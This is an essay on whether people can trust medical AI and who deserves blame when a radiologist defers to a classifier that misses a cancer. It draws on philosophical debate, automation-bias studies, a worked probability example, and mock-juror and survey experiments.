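A definition like Nickel's now has some support outside philosophy. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* reports that an international panel of experts agreed to define trust in health AI as giving a system discretionary power over a specific task. The panel also agreed that people should promote such trust only where it is well grounded.

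### Intentions built into a machine

In *Intentional machines* (2022), Georg Starke and colleagues argue that AI systems display a kind of intention, mediated by technology, and that people can therefore assess a system's intentions as well as its reliability and competence.

Starke and colleagues take one example from the sociologist Bruno Latour, a key once used in Berlin apartment houses. After unlocking the front door, a tenant could get the key back only by pushing it through the keyhole to the other side and locking the door behind him. Starke and colleagues count the key as an agent in this thin sense, because it got people to lock the door whether or not they felt like it. They also point out that people ordinarily talk about trusting bridges, cars and institutions.

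Hatherley replies that people also say "jealous" when they mean "envious", but that does not make jealousy and envy the same thing. As for built-in intentions, a carpenter may make a table to impress his family, but the table itself does not have that intention.

In their defence of trust, Starke and Ienca put the system's "intentions" in quotation marks and say that its developers imbue it with them. Asking what a classifier intends therefore means asking what its makers tuned it to do, which is a good question for a family to ask. Two classifiers might have the same overall accuracy even though one company set out to reduce needless biopsies and the other to miss as few cancers as possible. Of all the defences of trust, this one still looks the most likely to obscure who is responsible, because a company could misread it as permission to talk about what the system "intended".

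Starke and Ienca focus less on what trust is than on how it goes wrong. They point out that a person can trust a good system for a bad reason, such as convenience. The patient may come to no harm, but someone who trusts this way will sooner or later trust a bad system too. The reason for trusting also affects blame. If the radiologist had deferred to the system because it was late on a Friday and he wanted to go home, the output and the death would have been the same, but he would have been much more at fault.

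*Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023) criticises narrow definitions of trust for limiting our ability to distrust things that are not agents. If a definition rules out trusting a classifier, it seems to rule out distrusting it too. A patient who suspects that commercial pressure shaped the system would then have to say that she distrusts the company. That is arguably an improvement, because she can complain to a company, but she would need to know which company it was.

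### Trusting what nobody can explain

A 2025 dispute concerns whether people can trust a system whose outputs nobody can explain. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argues that the kinds of trust appropriate for AI do not require explanations, though other kinds plausibly do. Ning Fan replied that opacity disqualifies a system from being trusted. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, thinks Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. As Robertson puts the view, we can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if we have a sound inductive basis for doing so, such as a long record of correct results.

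The radiologist had a basis of this kind. If Baron is right, the radiologist trusted the system appropriately, even though the patient died. This helps to defend him against blame for deferring, but it gives the family no explanation. Baron's argument is about whether a doctor needs an explanation before trusting a system, not whether a family is owed one afterwards. Someone could agree with Baron and still think that hospitals should prefer systems that can be explained, so that they can tell people more when things go wrong.

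Fan's position would presumably place the fault earlier. If it is never appropriate to trust an opaque system, then a hospital that encourages its radiologists to trust one has made a mistake before any patient arrives. The family could then blame the hospital, but they would be blaming it for adopting a system that misses fewer cancers than its staff do.

Baron's view also leaves people responsible, because someone has to make sure that the inductive basis stays sound. A system's record with one hospital's patients may not predict how well it will work with another's, and the record may go out of date when the hospital buys a new scanner. The radiologist cannot detect these problems by looking at X-rays one at a time.

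### Evidence about the wording

Most of these definitions would keep responsibility with people if everybody understood them. Ryan and Hatherley worry that people who do not will hear "trustworthy AI" and start to think the system itself could be at fault. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same account of a missed cancer, except that the hospital calls its system "trustworthy" in one version and "reliable" in the other. Both groups would say how much they blame the developer, the hospital and the radiologist. If Ryan is right, the group that read "trustworthy" should blame the people less. But if they take the word as an assurance, they might blame the developer more.

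The closest well-known experiment is about art. After Christie's sold an AI-generated portrait for $432,000, Ziv Epstein and colleagues studied who people thought deserved the credit. They reported in 2020 that describing the AI as an agent rather than a tool changed how humanlike it seemed to people, which in turn affected how much credit and responsibility they gave to the artist and the technology's developers. So wording can change how people assign responsibility, at least for a painting. It may matter less for a death in hospital, because people already have firm ideas about what doctors owe their patients.

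In two studies with about a thousand participants in total, Markus Langer and colleagues (2022) varied whether a system was called an "algorithm", a "computer program" or "artificial intelligence". The term affected how complex people thought the system was and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it. The researchers measured trust but did not vary whether the system was described as trustworthy, so neither study tests whether calling a system trustworthy changes whom people blame for harm.

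*Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* provides some indirect evidence from interviews with patients at a hospital that used AI to help diagnose prostate cancer. One patient, Benjamin, explained his confidence by listing a successful hernia operation, knee replacement and shoulder treatment at three other hospitals. These experiences were not evidence about the software, but his trust in the staff seems to have extended to their tools. The interviews also brought out the importance of accountable health professionals, so for these patients, trusting the AI apparently did not relieve the professionals of responsibility. However, the patients were discussing care in general rather than an injury, and the study did not test the effect of different wording.

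Nickel doubts that trust does much to create responsibility gaps, even when a system's humanlike presentation encourages that trust. He finds the number of people who design, deploy and maintain a system a more plausible explanation. The lawsuits over the TruDi surgical system fit his explanation. The seller argues that it only distributed the product, a defence that would work equally well for a tool without AI, such as a drill.

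If language or design does confuse people, the word "trustworthy" may not be the main cause. Nickel quotes an article by Siau and Wang advising technology managers that people will trust an AI more readily if it looks like a humanoid or a loyal pet. A language model that tells a patient it is sorry to hear about her symptoms could have a similar effect, even if its maker's website never mentions trust. A classifier that displays "benign, 97%" is much less likely to make anyone think of it as a colleague. Ryan's change of vocabulary would not alter either system.

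### Borrowed words

In 2023 the philosopher Ophelia Deroy examined why official documents keep using phrases like "trustworthy AI" when many philosophers object to them. She argues that one excuse for the phrases, that the public already thinks of AI in human terms, exaggerates the evidence. People's beliefs about AI may not even be consistent, she adds, since someone can talk to a machine as if it had feelings but deny, if asked, that it has any. She warns that official use of human terms could shape what people believe, with bad results. Like Ryan, she is making a prediction, but hers does not depend on any particular theory of trust.

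Giubilini accepts that words like "trust" and "responsibility" can mislead when applied to AI, but he also sees a use for them. Computer science has borrowed many words from human psychology, such as "learning", "memory" and "hallucinating". "Trust" and "responsibility" are riskier to borrow because they carry moral expectations, and people forget that they are using a metaphor. But anyone who seriously asks whether a machine can be trusted has to say what trust between people consists of, and anyone who asks whether AI has removed some of a doctor's responsibility has to say what that responsibility was before AI. Giubilini thinks the answers tell us more about medicine than about AI.

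The claim that patients can trust a radiologist in a way they cannot trust a classifier depends on what the radiologist offers beyond a reading of the scan. A radiologist can care whether the patient lives, explain what looked worrying on the X-ray, and face the family if the patient dies. Some of this may be more ideal than real, since many radiologists never meet the people whose scans they read. If patients are owed only an accurate reading, a more accurate classifier serves them better. If they are also owed a person who will explain the result and answer for it, the hospital has to provide one, and it already had that duty when radiologists read every scan alone.

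## Is it fair to blame the clinician who used the AI?

When a family wants someone to answer for a missed cancer, the hospital will usually send them to the radiologist who signed the report. He owes them an explanation, but many families will also blame him. Whether they should blame him depends partly on how likely cancer was, given that he and the system disagreed, and nobody in the story worked that out.

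### The clinician's duty

The argument for blaming the radiologist is that he had taken on the care of this patient, while the developer had built the system for patients in general. He suspected cancer, could have ordered a biopsy or asked a colleague to look, and was the last person who could have prevented the death. If relying on the software excused him, doctors would have less reason to look carefully at scans it had cleared.

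Like Ryan, *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* denies that a clinician's accountability can pass to a tool, but the clinician might still share responsibility with the people who made the tool. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that software developers also owe the patient a duty of care, and that the clinician, the developer or both may be responsible when something goes wrong. It warns that clinicians will probably bear an unjust burden unless they and the developers agree on how to share responsibility before anyone uses the system.

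Patients seem to want a doctor to be responsible. For *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 patients in Belgium. One said, "There has to be a physician behind it." The patients were more forgiving of doctors' errors than of AI's, apparently because a doctor is an identifiable person who can explain what happened. This supports making doctors answerable more than it supports blaming them.

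It is more convincing to say that the clinician should have disagreed with the system this time than that he could have refused to use it at all. Hospitals choose which systems to buy, and a radiologist in the Belgian study described a feeling that a department without AI might "miss the boat". Refusing would also have been bad for patients if the system did miss fewer cancers than the clinician.

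### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish thinks people tend to blame whoever was closest to the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its reputation, even though the operator had limited control over it.

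One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. Its angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped, only to return whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane. The French investigators described problems with training and with the feedback the pilots received, as well as the pilots' mistakes, while American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

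According to Elish, the pilot was blamed partly because of how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. This one did, so by that standard only the pilot could have failed.

Developers of assistive medical AI have similar protection. If the developer has disclosed that one in 200 "benign" results will be wrong, a wrong result is not a malfunction, and the doctor is expected to catch it. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) warn in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that clinicians could absorb legal liability for errors they have limited control over.

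Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. A software error made the machine report that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians delivered more. Patients sued the manufacturer, and the *New York Times* ran a headline blaming a "Computer Mistake". Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians also had no sign that anything was wrong except patients' reports of pain.

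The radiologist had a sign that something was wrong, because he disagreed with the output. This makes him easier to blame than a colleague who would have missed the tumour too, even though he read the X-ray better. *Diffused responsibility* asks whether it is fair to hold only the clinician accountable in a nearly identical case, where a doctor fundamentally disagrees with a system but follows it because it has always been right before.

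Elish's idea explains why we should distrust our first reaction, but we can't use it to determine how much blame an operator deserves. She chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, and she accepts that operators' mistakes contributed to them.

### Blame for following and for ignoring

Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers wrote in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that health care organisations expect doctors to use AI to reduce errors, but leave them to work out when to follow it and when to override it. In Texas McCombs' *Guiding Doctors in the Age of AI*, Patil says that if a doctor makes a mistake without the AI, people will ask why he did not take its recommendation, and if he follows the AI and it is wrong, they will hold him responsible because he is the human being. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), Myers calls this "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians".

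Patil and her colleagues predict that the pressure will cause burnout and further mistakes. Patil says they are extrapolating from research on people in general who second-guess themselves.

The double bind is unfair mainly if people judge the doctor by the outcome. A committee that reviewed the radiologist's decision without knowing what happened to the patient would ask whether the chance of cancer justified a biopsy, and it could give the same answer whether he had followed the AI or not. Doctors already make this kind of decision when a blood test contradicts their impression. But they can often look up how likely a disease is given the test result and the patient's symptoms, and nobody had told the radiologist how likely cancer was when he and the AI disagreed.

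### How likely was cancer?

An invented example shows how to calculate it. Suppose 1,000 patients like this one have scans, and 100 of them have cancer. The AI flags 95% of the cancers (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the healthy patients (its specificity). The radiologist has the same specificity but a sensitivity of 85%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the cancers the AI misses are no harder for him to see than any others.

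The AI flags 95 of the 100 patients with cancer and 90 of the 900 healthy patients. It clears the remaining 815 patients, 5 of whom have cancer. Its false omission rate, the share of its negative results that are wrong, is 5/815, or 0.6%. Its false discovery rate, the share of its positive results that are wrong, is 90/185, or 49%.

The radiologist suspects cancer in about 4 (85%) of the 5 patients whose cancer the AI missed, and in 81 (10%) of the 810 healthy patients it correctly cleared. That makes about 85 scans that he finds suspicious but the AI cleared, and about 4 of them, or 5%, show cancer. He sees nothing wrong in about 14 of the 95 cancers that the AI flagged and in 81 of its 90 false alarms. That makes about 95 scans that the AI flagged but he cleared, and about 15% of them show cancer.

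| AI's output | Radiologist's view | Scans | Cancers | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | Suspicious | 90 | 81 | 90% |
| Suspicious | Benign | 95 | 14 | 15% |
| Benign | Suspicious | 85 | 4 | 5% |
| Benign | Benign | 730 | 1 | 0.1% |

The AI is better than the clinician at finding cancer, since it misses 5 cancers where he would miss 15. When it clears a scan that worries him, it is right 95% of the time, but a 5% chance of cancer may still justify a biopsy.

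BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's reporting system for breast imaging, classes a finding as "probably benign" if the chance of cancer is no more than 2%, and recommends an early repeat scan. Above 2%, it recommends a biopsy. By that standard, the radiologist should have recommended a biopsy, and he should also recommend one when the AI flags a scan that looks fine to him.

The threshold may be different for other organs, because some biopsies are much riskier than a needle biopsy of the breast. If a biopsy were worthwhile only above a 10% chance of cancer, the radiologist would do best to follow the AI in both kinds of disagreement. The case description doesn't include the tumour's location, so we can't tell which threshold to use.

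The result also depends on how common cancer is. If only 5 of the 1,000 patients had it, as might happen in a screening programme, the chance of cancer after the same disagreement would be about 0.2%, and skipping the biopsy would be reasonable.

The assumption that their errors are independent matters too. The AI might miss mostly small, faint tumours that are also hard for a radiologist to see. If he would suspect only one of the 5 cancers that it missed, the chance of cancer when he suspects it and the AI doesn't would fall to about 1.2%, which is below the threshold for breast biopsies. If half of his false alarms were on scans that the AI also wrongly flagged, he alone would suspect cancer in fewer healthy patients, and the chance would instead rise to about 9%.

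The radiologist could not have worked any of this out from a screen that showed "benign". Even the false omission rate would have misled him, because the chance of cancer it gave was about one in 160, when his own suspicion had raised it to one in 20. The hospital could find the right figure by recording every disagreement and following up the patients.

The hospital would also have to choose carefully how to judge the results. An August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, as reported by Medical Economics, argued that where AI consistently outperforms humans, it also does better alone than with them. In this example, the AI alone is right about 905 of the 1,000 patients. Ordering a biopsy whenever either the AI or the radiologist is suspicious would be right about only 828, because it would send 81 more healthy people for biopsies, but it would miss about 1 cancer instead of 5. A hospital that looked only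 at accuracy would conclude that the radiologist was making things worse.

### Can clinicians catch the errors?

The calculation assumes that the radiologist forms his own opinion and keeps it. In practice, people often accept automated recommendations despite evidence against them, a tendency known as automation bias.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust in the product, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experimenters invented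 the suggestions, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong so often, so these figures do not measure how many errors get through in practice.

Other studies have found smaller effects. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in the brain. When the AI marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of the cases as unremarkable, compared with 63.3% without AI, but very experienced readers did not change their ratings. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found that wrong AI feedback reduced the accuracy of people reading X-rays by 4.8 percentage points, while correct feedback increased it by 13.4 points. Among students, wrong feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6 points.

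*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with seemingly much more reassuring results. Pathologists made an error by adopting a wrong AI output in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the model was wrong only 120 times, so they seem to have adopted its wrong outputs about one time in ten. A hospital will care more about the 0.2%, because it shows how often patients are affected, but the one-in-ten rate is more useful for judging a doctor who has received a wrong output.

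Clinicians may even find it easier to disagree with a machine than with a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists gave a second opinion on mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already read. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had done that reading. But the radiologists also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

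Language models can also be persuasive because they can cite sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer questions, then showed them a model's answers with citations and let them revise their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

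The physicians had to judge whether each source supported the model's answer, as we would want a careful doctor to do. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, and the experimenters did not assign the supportive citations at random. Still, it would be harsh to call doctors careless for changing their minds after reading evidence they found convincing.

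This suggests that telling doctors to stay alert will not be enough to make them catch the AI's errors. It doesn't show that automation bias is always an excuse. Most drivers sometimes speed, and we still blame a speeding driver who hits someone.

The radiologist may not have shown automation bias, since he noticed the disagreement and had good evidence that the system was usually right. He resembles the trainees in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast imaging simulation. In 19.4% of the cases where they put a scan in the correct BI-RADS category despite a misleading AI estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI.

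### What clinicians say

In interviews, clinicians usually say that they are responsible. For *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, Khumalo and Alaqra (2026) spoke to 18 professionals in cancer care and one AI developer. One interviewee said that if a patient receives a wrong interpretation, "it's always on the radiologist, not on the AI". A few were unsure who should be responsible, but most did not see responsibility as a problem because doctors are supposed to check the results.

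The 11 physicians in Koshmanova and colleagues' study also said that they remained responsible, but they were less comfortable with this because they did not control how the systems worked. One radiologist said that a system was not worth the money if he still had to supervise everything and take responsibility, and that it would be better if the developers took responsibility. *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (Nouis, Uren and Jariwala, 2025) reports a similar tension among clinicians at an English hospital trust, who felt ultimately liable for patients while depending on outputs that they could not interpret.

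In the United States, where doctors widely worry about malpractice suits, being held responsible can put them off using AI. Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *It's still 100% on me*, asked 19 physicians to imagine using a system that recommends drugs and doses. The physicians said uncertainty about their legal position would lead them to avoid its outputs. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, point out that doctors who expect blame for ignoring the AI may hesitate to use their own judgement, while those who expect blame whatever they do may ignore the AI altogether.

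Clinicians' willingness to accept responsibility is not strong evidence that blaming them is fair. Their profession trains them to accept it, and many may mean only that they would have to answer for the decision. They may also overestimate how well they can resist bad advice. Some of Khumalo and Alaqra's participants had noticed automation bias, but in their colleagues. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, one trainee said, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it." Three others admitted that an AI's output had nearly swayed them.

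### When blame is fair

It is fair to blame a clinician for following a wrong AI output only if they had a reasonable chance of doing otherwise. That requires enough time, suitable training, knowledge of the relevant error rates and real freedom to disagree.

Hospitals often buy AI to save time, which makes careful checking less likely. AHRQ, the US government's agency for health care quality research, warns that automation bias is a particular risk under time pressure and heavy workloads, and that clinicians may have to review outputs less carefully to get the promised savings. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested the effect of time pressure on experts who were estimating the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. They abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong AI output in about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, but their errors seemed to be larger under it. If a manager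 allows two minutes for a scan that takes five to check properly, the manager deserves at least some of the blame for what the radiologist misses.

Training sessions for the systems that Khumalo and Alaqra's participants used typically lasted an hour or two. Even much longer training may not stop clinicians from being misled by AI errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT about invented patients. Those who received answers with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct ones. Myers and his colleagues recommend simulations, in which doctors could practise disagreeing with a system without endangering anyone. A radiologist who had skipped such training would be easier to blame than one whose hospital had never offered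 it.

The error rates must include how often a disagreement between the radiologist and the system turns out to be cancer at that hospital, and for which patients the system does badly. Nobody will have these figures when a system is new, which is a reason to order more biopsies until the hospital has collected the data.

A radiologist who can override the AI's output is still not really free to disagree with it if his department questions every biopsy the AI did not recommend, or if he can't get a second opinion until next week. He is freer if he can order the biopsy, write down why, and expect his colleagues to judge the decision by what he knew, even when the result is benign, as it will be 19 times out of 20 in the example above.

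Lang and colleagues do not say what their radiologist knew or what conditions he worked under. If his hospital had told him that one in 20 cases in which a radiologist disagreed with the system was cancer, and he had time to think and a biopsy was safe and easy to arrange, then he was careless not to recommend one, and the family can fairly blame him. If he knew only that the system was more accurate than he was, the family would have a stronger complaint against a hospital that had used it for years without counting how often its radiologists were right to disagree.

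## Whom do people blame in experiments and surveys?

Few families or jurors deciding whether to blame a radiologist would ask how often cancer is found in cases where he disagreed with an AI system. Researchers study how people assign blame by giving them short invented cases and asking who was at fault. The answers seem to conflict, partly because the researchers asked different questions. In some studies people mostly blame the doctor, while in others they also hold the hospital or the developer responsible.

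### Mock jurors and a missed abnormality

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They recruited 1,334 US adults to act as jurors in a malpractice suit. 652 read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and 682 read about one who missed a lung cancer, which delayed treatment and led to the patient's death. Xi and Shroff's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) quotes the only question they answered: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" Answering no meant siding with the patient.

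The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of each case. In one version there was no AI. In the others the radiologist used an AI system, which either missed the abnormality as he did or flagged it. Some participants also learned an error rate. If the AI had missed the abnormality, they learned that its false omission rate was 1%, and if it had flagged it, that its false discovery rate was 50%. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of each group that sided with the patient:

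| What the AI did | Error rate given | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| Missed it | None | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Missed it | 1% of negative results wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| Flagged it | None | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| Flagged it | 50% of positive results wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

An AI that made the same mistake as the radiologist neither helped nor hurt him, since the small differences from the version without AI could be chance. An AI that caught what he missed hurt him considerably, which Bernstein calls an "AI penalty". In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, he suggests this penalty may arise because people often think AI is "magic and gets everything perfect".

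However, some of the penalty may be fair. An AI warning gives a radiologist a reason to look again or ask a colleague, so even a juror who knew that AI makes mistakes could reasonably expect more of a radiologist who was warned than of one who worked without AI.

The error rates made participants more lenient in the bleed case, by 16 percentage points when the AI had missed the bleed and 24 when it had flagged it. In the cancer case, the differences were only about 7 and 6 points. With roughly 136 people in each group, differences that small could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that participants may have thought the two conditions and their outcomes differed in severity.

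It is not clear that the error rates should have had this effect. A false discovery rate of 50% means that half of the scans the AI flags do show a bleed. The radiologist's reading lowers that chance, but in the last section's invented example it was still 15% after he had cleared a flagged scan. A juror who thought this through might decide that ignoring the flag was reckless. Participants instead became more forgiving, apparently because they took the figure to mean that the AI was often wrong. The researchers similarly think that reminding people of one party's imperfection may make them more tolerant of errors in perception.

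The false omission rate is also easy to misread because it depends on how common bleeds are. If only one scan in 100 showed a bleed, a program that cleared every scan would have a rate of 1%. Jurors might take that rate as proof that an excellent system missed the bleed, which would suggest that the bleed was very hard to see. They would need to know how common bleeds are before they could use the rate to judge the system or the radiologist.

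The radiologist in the cases participants read about saw nothing wrong with the scan, whereas the deferential radiologist suspected cancer and put his suspicion aside. Jurors might judge him more harshly than someone who missed the tumour, because his suspicion was correct.

### Accepting and rejecting advice

In a 2021 experiment by Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer, about 2,000 American adults read about a physician who received a treatment recommendation from an AI system. The system recommended either standard or non-standard care, the physician either accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. *From Assistance to Autonomy* (Dina, Tent and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that mock jurors do not judge clinicians more harshly for following AI advice that matches the standard of care.

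Accepting the AI's advice to give standard care protected the physician compared with rejecting it, but rejecting advice to give non-standard care did not bring a similar benefit. Participants seem to have cared about both whether the treatment was usual and whether the physician had followed the AI's advice.

Their judgment of the radiologist who deferred to the system would have depended on the usual care for patients like his. If radiologists normally recommend a biopsy whenever they suspect cancer, the system's "benign" reading was in effect advice to depart from standard care. If deferring to the system has become accepted practice, he followed standard care and might expect some protection.

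The experiment and Bernstein's results suggest that mock jurors judge clinicians more harshly for wrongly ignoring the AI than for wrongly following it, so the double bind described in the last section is lopsided.

### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein and colleagues next tested whether the radiologist could reduce the penalty by working differently. In the follow-up, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The treating doctor wanted to give t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can make a brain bleed worse, so the patient had a CT scan first. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal. The radiologist concluded there was no bleed, and the patient received the drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

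Half of the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that he had looked at it first without the AI and then with it, reaching the same conclusion both times. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the preprint of the study, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient after a single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after two. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the lower figure is close to the one for a radiologist who did not use AI.

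The radiologist who read the scan twice spent more effort on it and also formed an opinion before the AI could influence him. The experiment cannot show which of these differences between the versions mattered to participants. They might have been just as forgiving if he had looked at the scan twice after seeing the flag.

Before reading the case, participants learned that a radiologist must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use in the circumstances. By that test, a second look counts in his favour. But in both versions he dismissed a correct warning just before the patient received a drug that would be dangerous if the warning was right. He did not ask a colleague in either version. The radiologist may not have chosen how many times to read the scan. If the hospital sets up its software to show the AI's result first, its radiologists could face harsher verdicts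 than equally careful radiologists elsewhere.

In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird warns that the penalty discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI, and that patients suffer anxiety and unnecessary tests as a result. Those harms are real, but some of the extra tests would be worth doing, even if the radiologist ordered them out of fear of a lawsuit.

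Nobody knows whether a second reading would also help when the AI misses the abnormality. It might do more harm than good to a radiologist who deferred to the AI, because if he had recorded his suspicion before seeing the AI's "benign" result, the family's lawyer could show the jury that he had spotted the cancer.

These experiments also differ from real trials in that participants read a short account online and answered alone, without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. Researchers have little choice, because most malpractice cases settle out of court and the rest take years. The experiments are better evidence of which facts influence people's judgments than of how many real jurors would find against a radiologist.

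### What people expect of the hospital

Bernstein and colleagues asked only about the radiologist, while Choi, Kim and colleagues asked about the hospital in two experiments, reported in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (2026). Participants read about an unintended injury caused by medical care, then rated how responsible the hospital was and how likely they would be to complain or take legal action against it.

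The first experiment had about 300 participants, nearly all of them in Britain. On average, they rated the hospital's responsibility at 4.67 when a physician had acted alone, 5.10 when a physician had worked with AI, and 5.80 when the AI had acted alone. The gap between physician alone and AI alone was about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large for an experiment of this kind. Adding AI to a physician's work raised the rating by about 0.3 standard deviations.

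For the second experiment the researchers recruited about 600 people, mostly in Britain and the United States, and described the collaboration between physician and AI in three ways. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* explains them. In autonomous collaboration the AI does the main task and the physician has only a limited oversight role. In sequential collaboration the AI produces an output, which the physician then reviews or builds on. In interactive collaboration the physician makes an independent assessment and works the AI's input into it. The average ratings were as follows, with higher numbers meaning more responsibility or a greater likelihood of acting:

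| Who provided the care | Hospital's responsibility | Complaint | Legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| Autonomous collaboration | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| Sequential collaboration | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Interactive collaboration | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Physician alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

Giving a physician a limited oversight role did not improve the hospital's standing, and even having a physician review the output made no clear difference. Only interactive collaboration between physician and AI reduced responsibility and complaints to about the level for a physician alone. The apparent effect of collaboration on legal action compared with AI alone could be due to chance.

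Yeun Joon Kim, one of the researchers, thinks people react badly because they believe that AI cannot diagnose their particular situation. But participants may also have blamed the hospital simply because it made a risky decision in letting software treat patients with little supervision.

All three measures concern the hospital, so the experiments do not show how the physician's share of the blame changed. People may have blamed everyone more when AI was involved, or moved some blame from the physician to the hospital. Interactive collaboration could likewise have reduced the total blame, or just moved some back to the physician.

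The researchers suggest that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. That is good advice for a hospital whose physicians have time to make their own assessments. But a hospital that describes its work this way without giving them that time might avoid complaints while leaving its physicians to take the blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zones.

The deferential radiologist examined the X-ray himself and formed his own view, so the public might well see his work as interactive and blame his hospital less, even if the hospital was more at fault than he was.

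### One answer or several

Surveys can ask about all the parties at once, but the results depend heavily on how many each respondent is allowed to choose. Suppose 100 people all think that a radiologist deserves most of the blame for a missed cancer and that the hospital and the developer deserve some. If they can choose only one party, all 100 will choose the radiologist, and the hospital and developer will seem blameless. If the same people, with the same opinions, can choose several parties, all 100 will choose all three.

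Two real surveys differ in a similar way. In *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care*, Benda, Desai and colleagues (2024) surveyed 500 adults chosen to represent the American population by age, race and gender. When a professional and a computer program worked together and a medical error occurred, 82% held the professional responsible, 6% the company that made the program, and 4% the hospital or clinic that bought it. People were asked to select all the answers that applied, but the answers add up to exactly 500, so each person seems to have given only one.

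*Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry* (Mihut, Pantea and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 287 people in Romania, including dental and legal professionals, forensic physicians, health care administrators and patient representatives. One question, about malpractice involving AI, let them choose several parties. The treating clinician again came first, with 77%, but 50% chose the developer and 28% the health care institution. The question format probably explains much of the contrast, since the clinician's figure was nearly the same while the others were several times higher. It may not explain all of it, because the two groups of respondents were very different and the Romanian sample was not designed to represent the public.

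Clinicians tend to spread responsibility more widely than patients do. Dina and colleagues cite a 2021 survey by Khullar and colleagues in which the public mostly held physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often assigned liability to developers and institutions. Self-interest may explain this difference, but physicians also know better than the public how little control they have over the software. In a small vignette study by Berghea and colleagues, however, physicians accepted moral responsibility themselves but wanted their institutions to share it.

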